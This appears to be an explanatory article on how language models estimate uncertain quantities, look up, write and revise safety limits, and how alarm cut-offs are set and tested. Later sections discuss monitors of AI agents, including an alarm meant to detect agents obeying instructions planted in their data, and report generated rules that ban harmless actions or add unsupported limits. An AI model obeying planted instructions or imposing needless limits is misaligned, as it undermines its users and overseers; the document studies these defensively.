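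In symbols, if the model gives an estimate ŷ with an interval from *l* to *u*, and *q* is the ratio chosen in step 4, the corrected interval is

$$\hat{y} \pm q\,(u-l)$$

If the new question is no different in kind from the 39 old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined order. The hospital uses the 38th smallest of the old ratios because the new ratio has a 38 in 40 chance, or 95%, of being no larger. In general, with *n* old questions, the hospital takes the ratio at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The method doesn't depend on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, but the corrected intervals will be narrower if the model gives wider intervals on questions where its estimates are furthest off.

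Hobor and colleagues found that this correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. The paper says the intervals became two to five times as wide, but its formula makes them four to ten times as wide. The formula applies the multiplier to the interval's full width on each side of the estimate, whereas an interval usually extends only half its width on each side. In the fever example, a multiplier of 2.5 turned an interval of 4 points into one of 20.

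Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 old questions for each model and subject, but the formula requires at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. With 19 to 38 questions, the multiplier is the largest ratio, so one very bad answer can determine the width of every later interval. This was the case in the Zagreb study, which had at most 30 questions for each correction.

Epstein and colleagues used a version of the correction that widens every interval by the same amount at both ends. It suits FermiEval, where every answer is a power of ten, and it brought the models close to their stated coverage. Scaling the correction to each interval's width works better when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. With either version, the corrected range can be too wide to use. If the correction is two powers of ten, a range of 1,000 to 10,000 becomes 10 to 1,000,000.

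The main obstacle for a new threshold is finding similar questions with known answers. A hospital with good records can find many questions about how often patients deteriorate, but few about how long nurses would spend on alerts from a system that nobody has installed. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be none. Questions about common events would be a poor substitute, because if the new question is harder than the old ones, the rank argument fails and the corrected interval will be too narrow. The interval will also be too narrow if the model saw the old answers during training, since its errors on those questions will be unusually small. Organisers of human panels have much the same difficulty finding seed questions.

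The 95% is also an average over questions. The intervals could contain the true value 99% of the time for common conditions and 80% of the time for rare ones, and still average 95%. If the threshold concerns a rare condition, the hospital should use questions about rare conditions for the correction, even though there are fewer of them.

### Simulated panels

A simulated panel consists of several runs of a language model, each given an expert role. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, five runs take roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Another run summarises their answers for a second round, as in the Delphi procedure.

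Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how many hacking or security tasks an AI agent can complete. A panel saw the results of all the agents except one and estimated the missing result in a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task dropped to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels had been using the names.

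The correlation across all results on the BountyBench benchmark overstates how well the panels estimate. The benchmark includes three types of task, and agents do far better at repairing software flaws than at finding them. Knowing that is enough to get a high correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71. On another benchmark, CyberGym, the largest errors came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A safety team would be in that position if it asked about a model more capable than any yet released.

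The panels' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for a plausible range without specifying a confidence level, and they warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. Someone who treated them as 90% intervals would be wrong two to six times as often as expected.

Averaging more runs of the same model does little to improve an estimate. Averaging cancels errors only when some answers are too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.5 million answers to estimation questions from 15 fairly small models. On any given question, runs of the same model tended to be wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging 30 runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers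 to each question had been centred on the true value, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Discussion made the runs agree without making them much more accurate. Three rounds shrank the spread of answers within a team of five by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with each model's own team, although no mixture did better than the most accurate model. Larger models may share less of their error, but Lorenz and Fritz saw a similar pattern with the larger models they used. On a set of ransomware questions, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same model and 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After discussion, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five roles played by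 one model is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right, and disagreement between different models is a better warning sign.

### Comparisons with human panels

Many quantities in risk models have no known true value, so researchers compare the estimates of panels simulated by language models with those of human panels. In a study led by Malcolm Murray, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from an AI model, considering five increasingly capable models. The chance without help was 25%. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human panel A by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6 points.

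If GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of panel A, and panel B was 16.6 points from panel A, then GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from panel B. The comparison shows that a simulated panel can resemble one group of experts, and that experts disagree widely on this question. It does not show that the models are as good as experts, because nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

The simulated panels were less consistent on sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz used them to repeat a 2019 study in which ice specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added observations made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Repeating a human study with new evidence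 would take months, but no one can yet tell whether the models' lower figures are more accurate.

### How an ambiguous question misled the panels

The most instructive disagreement was about ransoms. According to the experts' information sheet on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was what the average ransom would be across all successful attacks once attackers had help from AI. The intended quantity was the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. In each simulated panel, four of the five runs multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims including those who pay nothing, which fits the question's wording at least as well as the intended reading.

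Such a mistake can cause further error later in the calculation. If the risk model then multiplied the estimate by the 30% payment rate, which would be correct for the intended figure, it would count the rate twice. The expected ransom per attack would be about $50,000 instead of $165,000.

Discussion made the error worse in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel. The one run that used the intended meaning saw that its estimate of $575,000 was far above the others and reduced it to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the run that used the intended meaning kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed in the payment rate.

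Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared only in the step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so someone who read only the written justifications would have missed it. They then reworded the question to ask explicitly for the average among victims who pay. With the least capable AI, every estimate was now within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates also stayed within 6% of the human median for more capable AI, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median for the most capable AI.

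The organisers knew to look for a mistake because they had human answers to compare with. An organiser without a human panel could still have noticed that GPT-5.1's first estimates were $560,000 in one run and about $180,000 in the other four. Answers that split into two groups like this probably reflect different readings of the question, and averaging them would hide the problem.

### Nine experts and their simulated counterparts

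The ransom question came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study Fritz co-authored that also compared estimates from people and models. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using the IDEA protocol, the experts estimated how AI would change ten factors in a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They considered five levels of AI ability for each factor, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates twice. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions, having it play five expert roles.

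The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Estimates of the number of attackers can diverge further than estimates of a probability, which can't exceed 100%.

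Errors in estimated quantities also compound. Annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attacks per attacker, times the chance of success, times the damage per successful attack. If a model gives the same chance of success as human estimators but half their figure for each of the other three factors, its total is one eighth of theirs. In this scenario, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

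Models don't always err on the low side, however. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to two other models, with these median answers for attackers who have the most capable AI:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year using the human figures, about 8,400 using GPT-5.1's and 157,500 using Claude Opus 4.1's. An organisation could get a reassuring or an alarming estimate by choosing a different model, and the difference would not be apparent from the models' written reasons. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but set them at very different levels.

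Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also less uncertain than the human experts, and its five roles disagreed with one another less than the nine experts did. The experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use, but the model's uncertainty did not follow this pattern. The model also sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder problems would help attackers less, even though the question stated that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The experts made mistakes as well. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

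Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts for eight other attack scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They describe their figures as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario with a human panel, the simulated estimates were lower than the panel's, so they think the totals in the others may be too low.

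### Combining a model's estimate with data

A model's estimate is safer to use as a prior, which is a statistical starting point that data can correct. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models for priors to use in simple medical prediction formulas. Each formula multiplies a patient's measurements by weights and adds the results. For each weight, the language model gave a best estimate and a standard deviation. The researchers repeated this with 100 differently worded descriptions of the task and combined the answers. They then updated the weights with patient data using Bayes' rule, which shifts a prior towards the data as evidence accumulates.

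One task was to detect urinary infections in people with dementia from home sensors. Clinical staff had confirmed whether an infection was present on only 371 days, across 78 people. The data were private, so the language models could not have seen them in training. The standard approach started with no information about which measurements mattered. With a prior from a language model, the formula reached the same accuracy more than six months earlier in the study, after about 15 confirmed results.

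The gains were largest when data were scarce. On five other tasks, at least one of the three language models gave better results than an uninformative prior. Results varied by model, and for heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo's prior was little better than an uninformative one. Capstick and colleagues recommend using the data to test whether a model's prior improves on an uninformative one before relying on it. Their formulas predict which patients are ill, so the results support using language models to help build a predictor but don't show that a model can choose the threshold for acting on the predictor's output.

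How much a prior helps or harms depends on the width of its interval. In the fever example, an interval of 18% to 22% carries as much weight as observing about 1,500 patients. Suppose the hospital then follows 90 patients and nine (10%) deteriorate. Combining these results with the model's original interval barely changes the estimate, which falls to about 19% and is still above the 17% needed for an alert. The corrected interval of 10% to 30% carries the weight of only about 60 patients, and combining it with the same data gives 14%, so the hospital would not introduce the alert.

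### From agreeing with experts to setting a threshold

Arguments for relying on simulated panels usually start from their agreement with human panels. Murray and colleagues argue that models only need to match human forecasters, not beat them, because they are much faster and cheaper. That is a good argument when the alternative is no estimate. But a model can agree with experts and still lead to a threshold that fails to keep people safe, for several reasons.

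The experts may be wrong, since human panels are often overconfident and the two malware panels could not both have been close to the truth. Agreement between a model and a panel is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent panels, because the model has probably learned from articles that the same experts wrote or read. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, but consider it essential that a model is accurate on related questions with known answers and that its estimates respond to relevant evidence.

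Agreement on the best estimate, the figure most people would think to compare, is also weak evidence of agreement on unlikely outcomes. Suppose a simulated panel agrees with the tank experts that the median response time is 10 minutes, but puts the 95th percentile at 13 minutes instead of 20. The alarm would then go off at 14.69 metres instead of 14.55. If the crew took 20 minutes while the tank was filling at its fastest rate and the gauge was reading 5 cm low, the level would reach 15.14 metres and the tank would overflow.

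Models' estimates agree most with people's on probabilities and on situations close to what has already happened, and least on open-ended quantities and distant projections. Thresholds for rare disasters depend heavily on these harder estimates, so good agreement on everyday questions is a poor guide to how well a model will make them.

A model will produce a cost ratio if asked, but it doesn't bear the consequences or answer to the patients, so the medical director still chooses the ratio.

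Organisers can avoid most of these problems by using models to prepare for a human panel. They can put the draft questions to two or three models and read the reasoning, which should expose ambiguous wording before the experts see it. Where similar questions with known answers exist, organisers can use them to correct the models' intervals. They can then calculate the threshold at both ends of the models' combined range. If the decision is the same at both ends, the quantity probably needs little of the experts' attention. If the decision changes, as it did for the fever alert, the panel should start with that quantity.

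## Using language models to look up, write and revise limits

Engineers setting thresholds use language models to estimate unknown quantities, but also to find a limit that a manual or regulation already states, to write a new rule from a description of a danger, and to change a number in a rule that no longer fits the evidence. Models' overconfidence about estimates matters less for a stated limit, because anyone with the document can check the answer. A new or revised rule has no such document to check against, so engineers can judge it only by how it performs, including in harmless situations where it should do nothing.

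### Finding a stated limit and applying it

The Arduino Due and the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010 are small circuit boards from the same manufacturer. The Due accepts 6 to 16 volts through its power input pin, while the MKR's limit is 5.5 volts, so a 9-volt supply suits the Due but could damage the MKR. In *BoardSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B, a small Google language model, a description of each board connected to a 9-volt supply. The model called both connections safe, even though the prompt contained each board's limits.

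BoardSafety is a benchmark of 298 such situations, built from manufacturers' documents. For each one, a model must answer that the operation is safe, that it is unsafe, or that the description leaves out necessary information. The researchers tested six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 69%, depending on the model and the prompt. Answering "unsafe" every time would have scored 48%, and only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt were clearly better than that.

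Giving the models the board's limits raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and asking for step-by-step reasons added about four more. With both, the models called 25% of unsafe operations safe, down from 66%, but they also called 48% of safe operations unsafe, up from 35%.

Gemma-3-12B scored highest, at 69%, but had serious weaknesses. In 16 pairs of questions that differed only in the board, it got both answers right 11 times. In another 15 pairs, the value was 5% below the limit in one question and 5% above it in the other. The model got both right four times, about as often as expected from tossing a coin for each answer. It also recognised only 8 of the 41 cases in which the description left out a necessary figure.

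Larger models are likely to do better on these questions, but some can calculate a limit and still fail to apply it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 recent models engineering problems about loaded beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed was beyond the point of collapse, so the correct response was "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra rejected nearly all of these, even at 0.01% beyond the limit. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beam problems and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 2, although both could calculate the collapse load almost exactly when asked for it separately. In one problem with a load 30% above the collapse load, Opus 5 noted that the load was too high but still marked the problem "solved".

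An ambiguity in the beam questions explains part of this, but Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams after the researchers removed it. Asking a narrower question helped more. On a new set of 40 impossible beams and disks, Opus 5 accepted 21 when asked for a full set of results. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and none of the valid designs. Letting it run Python code made no detectable difference. The code often printed a limit below the stated load or speed, but Opus 5 still answered "solved".

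It is safer to use a language model to find the limit and ordinary code to compare it with the reading. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) describes a building-monitoring system whose developers moved these comparisons into code after their language model got some wrong. The code compares a reading with a limit only if both are in the same unit, and otherwise reports the reading as unrated. If several standards cover the same measurement, it applies the strictest, so nobody can get a favourable result by choosing a lenient standard.

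Code can't help if the model gives it the wrong limit. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, asked a model whether a hydrogen store operating at 75.0 megapascals (MPa) complied with the relevant standards. The model replied that the pressure must not exceed 75.0 MPa. The standard says 70.0, and the model had copied the figure from the question. Liu and colleagues list five ways in which a model can misreport a limit:

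- It gives the wrong number.
- It gives the wrong unit, such as bar instead of MPa.
- It applies the limit too widely, for example to all storage instead of stationary storage.
- It turns "shall" into "should".
- It drops a condition, such as "when pressure exceeds 50 MPa".

GPT-4o got 16% of such details wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. For one small model, the error rate rose from 22% with the shortest sets of documents to 36% with the longest, which is a reason to supply the relevant chapter instead of a whole library. Accuracy can also be too low with short documents. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) used ten safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. The best configuration extracted 84% of the information correctly, below the 90% that the researchers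 required for use without human checks.

### When several readings are high at once

A set of correct limits can still miss a danger if each limit applies to one reading at a time. American workplace regulations deal with this by adding up fractions. If *C*ᵢ is the concentration of substance *i* and *L*ᵢ is its limit, the combined exposure to *n* substances is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{L_i}$$

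When readings are expressed as fractions of their limits, a total above 1 is a cause for concern even if every substance is below its own limit. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gives the example of a room with 56 ppm of carbon monoxide (limit 70), 1,640 ppm of carbon dioxide (limit 2,000), 44 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre (limit 55) and 810 ppb of organic vapours (limit 1,000). Each reading is about 80% of its limit, and the fractions add up to 3.23.

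Iqbal tested five models on 60 scenarios. In 20 of them, a single reading was above its limit. In another 20, several readings were high but all were below their limits, and the expected answer was a precautionary warning with advice such as opening a window.

| | One reading above its limit: correct comparison | Correct warning | Correct action | Several high readings: correct warning | Correct action |
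|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 24% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 2% | 77% | 1% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 22% | 76% | 21% | 59% |
| Kimi | 100% | 3% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 10% | 8% | 3% | 2% |

The models compared a single reading with its limit almost perfectly. When several readings were high, they typically listed each one as within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

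The warning scores understate how well the models did, because a model got full marks only if it gave its verdict and the reason together. Scores were low even when a reading was clearly above its limit. The action scores are better evidence, and all five were lower when several readings were high. But the expected answers are open to dispute. The formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and it isn't obvious that carbon monoxide and fine particles should count together. Iqbal recommends that an industrial hygienist check these scenarios.

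The models were also older, and a newer model might give the warning without prompting. But a program that checked each reading separately against its limit would not have given the warning either. If combined exposure matters, the specification needs a limit on the total, which code can calculate.

### Writing a new rule

A model that writes a rule has to choose both the number and when the rule applies. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for rules that restrain AI agents. Each rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The researchers wrote rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 model write its own from descriptions of the dangers.

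The generated rules caught 87% of risky computer code in cases not shown to o1. For self-driving cars, they prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, whereas the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. The result for household robots is unclear. The paper reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky tasks, but it also calls this figure precision, which normally means the share of stopped tasks that were risky. It reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of risky tasks that were stopped. The rules may therefore have stopped 96% of the risky tasks or only 71%.

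Two of the driving rules show how a rule with a plausible number can still be wrong. One law limited speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule enforced the limit only in the fast lane. o1's collision rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. That is too late at 50 km/h, when a car braking hard needs about 12 metres to stop, and in slow traffic the rule would cause abrupt, unnecessary stops. The handwritten rule acted when the vehicle ahead was within 10 metres, and set separate distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

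Vague requirements led to false positives. Given the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. The handwritten rule allowed pouring only onto things on a list of what can safely get wet. Wang and colleagues recommend writing more precise requirements, so a person has to think through the harmless cases before asking for a rule.

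GPT-5, a newer model, had similar difficulties when it wrote plain-language rules for *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026). An agent used the rules after each step to check whether it had caused an incident. Without human corrections, the rules detected 85% of incidents involving computer code, 96% of those involving household robots, and 89% (39 of 44) of those involving web browsers. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which could miss other dangerous objects. Others were so general that they increased false positives, such as one consisting only of the statement that a microwave may cause a fire hazard.

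Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms when they tried their handwritten rules on 85 harmless tasks, but they report no such test for the generated rules. Detection rates alone can't show whether the generated rules are usable, because a rule that treated every action as an incident would detect every incident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct generated rules.

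### Changing a number to fit new evidence

In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) used language models to revise a rule for a simulated car's autopilot. The rule described conditions in which the car should stay in its lane. It did not match the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated runs with randomly chosen conditions.

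To guide each revision, software looks for the smallest change to a wrongly predicted run that would alter its outcome. In the paper's example, a rule predicts success if the car is moving and the vehicle in front is less than 5.0 units away. The car fails in a run with a distance of 4.2, but succeeds when the software changes the distance to 4.0. The language model therefore lowers the threshold to 4.1. The new threshold separates the two runs, but nothing explains why a car would be safer with another vehicle closer in front of it.

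Gaaloul and colleagues tried this with eight models or settings, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. Every revised rule matched all 198 runs.

This perfect fit is weak evidence because the researchers scored the rules on the same runs they had used to revise them. The software also checked each proposed rule against those runs before accepting it, so the process could hardly finish without a good match. A rule can pass such a test without capturing any cause of failure. For example, someone could keep the original rule and add 27 exceptions, each describing one mismatched run exactly. The amended rule would match all 198 runs but do no better than the original on a new one.

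Narrowing a rule can have the same effect. Under the paper's definitions, a rule that predicts success makes no prediction for runs that don't meet its conditions. If those runs don't count as mismatches, a model can remove errors by making the rule cover fewer runs. The paper doesn't report how many runs each revised rule still covered.

The revised rules also differed from one another. GPT-5, in its slower reasoning mode, reduced the rule to two simple conditions, either of which was enough. Gemini Pro added new conditions, upper limits and another variable. Both rules matched all the runs, so the runs can't show which is better. Matching 198 new runs would be much stronger evidence, giving 95% confidence that a rule is wrong in less than about 1.5% of runs under similar conditions.

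A good explanation is not a sign of a good revision. Experts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 full marks for its explanation but scored its rule 0.2 out of 1 for validity. GPT-5's reasoning mode scored 0.5 for its explanation and 1.0 for validity.

### Why a tighter limit may not be safer

Some models added limits that neither the data nor the stated operating conditions supported. In an example from Gaaloul and colleagues, a model changed a requirement that a quantity be above 0 to a requirement that it be between 0 and 8.

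Suppose the quantity is speed in metres per second, and the car may use its autopilot only while the rule holds. The original rule allows any speed, and the revised rule caps it at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The cap looks cautious because it keeps the autopilot from leaving its lane at high speed. If some of the failures in the test runs happened above that speed, the cap also improves the rule's score.

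But if the autopilot would leave its lane on only one in 1,000 trips above that speed, the cap would interrupt 999 trips that would have gone well for each failure it prevented. Interruptions can also be dangerous, since another vehicle may hit a car that stops in traffic, and a driver who suddenly has to take over may not be ready. A test that counts only lane departures would not measure the interruptions or the crashes they may cause.

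By the cost-ratio formula, the cap is still justified if leaving the lane is more than 999 times as bad as an unneeded interruption. Whoever is responsible for the car should make that judgement, and it should not enter the rule as a side effect of fitting the rule to 198 runs.

### Checking a limit that a model proposes

A hospital, plant or vehicle manufacturer can catch many of these errors by taking each proposed number through the following checks before using it:

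1. Ask for the source of every number. For a limit in a document, the source is the exact sentence and the edition, which a person should find in the original. For a number derived from data, it is the set of records and the calculation. For a value judgement, it is the person who made it. The cap of 8 would fail this check.

2. Compare the unit, scope and conditions with the source. A limit of 70 MPa is 700 bar, so writing "70 bar" would make it ten times too strict, and the opposite mistake would make it ten times too loose. The limit must also apply to this particular model of equipment, in this use. Once a person has confirmed these details, code can do the comparisons.

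3. Flag large changes, new limits and new variables. Gaaloul and colleagues recommend sending these back to the model even if its explanation is convincing. The size of a change should be judged by its effect. Raising the fuel tank's alarm from 14.65 to 14.85 metres changes the number by only 1.4%, but it cuts the time for the crew to respond from 15 minutes to five.

4. Test the old and new rules on cases that played no part in writing or revising them. These should include harmless cases, pairs just above and below the limit, and cases with a missing reading. The testers should count how many dangerous cases each rule misses and how many unneeded alerts or stops it causes.

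5. Have a named person approve the change. That person should see the old and new numbers, the source and the test results, and should have the authority to accept the consequences. If there is evidence of danger but no well-supported number yet, they can approve a temporary limit with an end date, so that an emergency cap doesn't become permanent because nobody looked at it again.

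## Setting a cut-off on data, testing it and revising it

An expert panel or a language model can suggest a cut-off, but only scores from real cases can show how often it will raise a false alarm. A hospital, plant or AI developer can set one in six steps:

1. Fix the false-alarm budget from the harms and staff time involved.
2. Collect harmless cases like those the system will meet in use. They must have played no part in building the model.
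3. Place the cut-off so that the expected false alarm rate is within the budget.
4. Check it on cases that played no part in placing it.
5. Run the system live with its alerts hidden from staff.
6. Switch the alerts on and set a date for review.

### Placing the cut-off

Suppose the ward with 1,000 patients, 20 of them in danger, finds enough nursing time to handle false alerts for 5% of the 980 who are not in danger, or 49 a day. The hospital picks 99 patients from past records who did not deteriorate and takes each patient's highest score on one day. The 95th lowest of these 99 scores becomes the cut-off, and the system alerts on any score above it.

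This is conformal prediction, the method that widened language models' intervals, applied to scores instead of errors. For a new harmless patient no different in kind from those 99, five of the 100 equally likely places in the combined order are above the cut-off, so the chance of a false alert is 5%. With *n* harmless cases and a budget of α, the cut-off is the score at position

$$(1-\alpha)(n+1)$$

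counting from the lowest and rounding up. The system should alert only on scores above the cut-off and not on scores equal to it. If the model gives whole-number scores, many patients may share the cut-off score, and alerting on all of them could exceed the budget.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have picked. The actual false alarm rate varies from set to set, because a set may contain unusually many or few high scores. The standard deviation of the rate is about 2.2 percentage points. For nine sets in ten, the rate is between about 2% and 9%, or 20 to 88 false alerts a day on this ward. It is above 5% for about 44% of sets. If the hospital uses 999 patients and takes the 950th lowest score as the cut-off, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

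A hospital that wants to be 95% sure its false alarm rate stays within 5% needs a higher cut-off. With 99 patients, it would have to use the second-highest score, which lowers the expected rate to 2% but means missing more patients in danger. With more data, it could be equally sure with a lower cut-off. One of Gao's tests had 372 harmless cases, enough to use the 12th-highest score, for an expected rate of 3.2%.

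Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on alarms for wrong mathematical answers and harmful conversations. Both guarantees held on new cases from the same source, and alarms set with the average guarantee caught more failures. They suggest using the stronger guarantee where a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough cases to support it.

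The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms. With 19 dangerous cases, a system that alerts on any score at or above the second lowest of their scores will miss a new dangerous case 10% of the time on average. But one cut-off can't keep both error rates low unless the model separates dangerous cases from safe ones well.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no false alarms does not prove that the rate is zero. According to the rule of three, if an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. No false alarms in 300 harmless cases therefore still allows a rate of about 1%. The exact requirement for showing that a rate is below α is

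$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

which gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Gao had only 23 harmless cases in a test of software that monitors AI agents working in a web browser. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no cut-off and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao refused to report the resulting false alarm rate of 0% as a success, because any alarm that never sounds achieves it.

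Dangerous cases are usually scarcer. If the ward's cut-off catches 14 of 20 patients in danger, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. With 100 such patients and the same estimate, the interval would extend about nine points either way.

These figures apply to independent cases. A patient who stays for a week provides seven days of scores, but those scores resemble one another and so give much less information than scores from seven different patients would.

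### What counts as one case

The ward's budget applies to a patient's whole day, but the software may calculate a new score every 15 minutes. If each check has a false alarm rate of 1% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over the 96 checks in a day is 62%. To keep that chance within 5% over 50 checks, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

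Real checks are not independent, because a patient with a high score at noon will probably still have one at 12:15. Over 50 checks, the share of patients with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if the same patients trigger one every time, to 50%, if no patient has more than one. The hospital can avoid guessing by setting the cut-off using each patient's highest score of the day, as in the example, because those scores already reflect how the checks are related.

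The cases used to set the cut-off must also be as long as future ones. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. The longer a normal response ran, the more of its text the alarms flagged. The false alarm rate can therefore rise if an AI agent's tasks become longer or a hospital starts calculating scores more often, even if the model and the cut-off stay the same.

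### When a cut-off within budget catches nothing

Developers often report the area under the curve, the chance that a dangerous case scores higher than a harmless one. A high value doesn't guarantee that the alarm is useful when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose six of 100 harmless cases score 99 and the other 94 score below 50, while every dangerous case scores 70. The area under the curve is 0.94. But to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the cut-off has to be at least 99, so the alarm catches no dangerous cases.

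Something similar happened in one of Gao's tests, in which an alarm read a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in its data. The alarm's area under the curve was 0.92, but at a cut-off meant for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. In two other tests, Gao's best alarms had areas of 0.96 and 0.93 and caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% budget. Those detection rates may be useful, but they are lower than one might expect from those areas.

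No choice of cut-off can compensate for a weak score. When Schirmer and colleagues used a checker trained to find harmful text as it appears, their alarm caught nearly all harmful responses. With a general-purpose checker on a different set of conversations, it caught fewer than 80%. For mathematical errors, at a false alarm rate of about 30%, an alarm based on a dedicated checker caught over 90% of wrong answers, while one based on the model's own confidence in its words caught about half.

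### Checking on unused cases and running silently

If the true false alarm rate is 5%, a check on 200 unused harmless cases should give about 10 false alarms, and 95% of such checks should give between 5 and 16. Getting 20 would be strong evidence that the new cases differ from those used to set the cut-off, or that the original set was unrepresentative by chance.

The unused cases must not be closely related to the cases the model was trained on. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of emails for testing detectors of phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information. The collection contains many rewritten versions of the same message, so when they split it at random, 96% of the test emails had a close relative among the training emails. To avoid this, testers should keep related cases together, for example by putting all of one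 patient's days on the same side of the split.

The outcomes must also come from a source other than the alarm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk that a language model produces unsafe text, but it defines that risk as a score from the software that screens the text. The limit therefore doesn't account for any kind of harm the software fails to detect.

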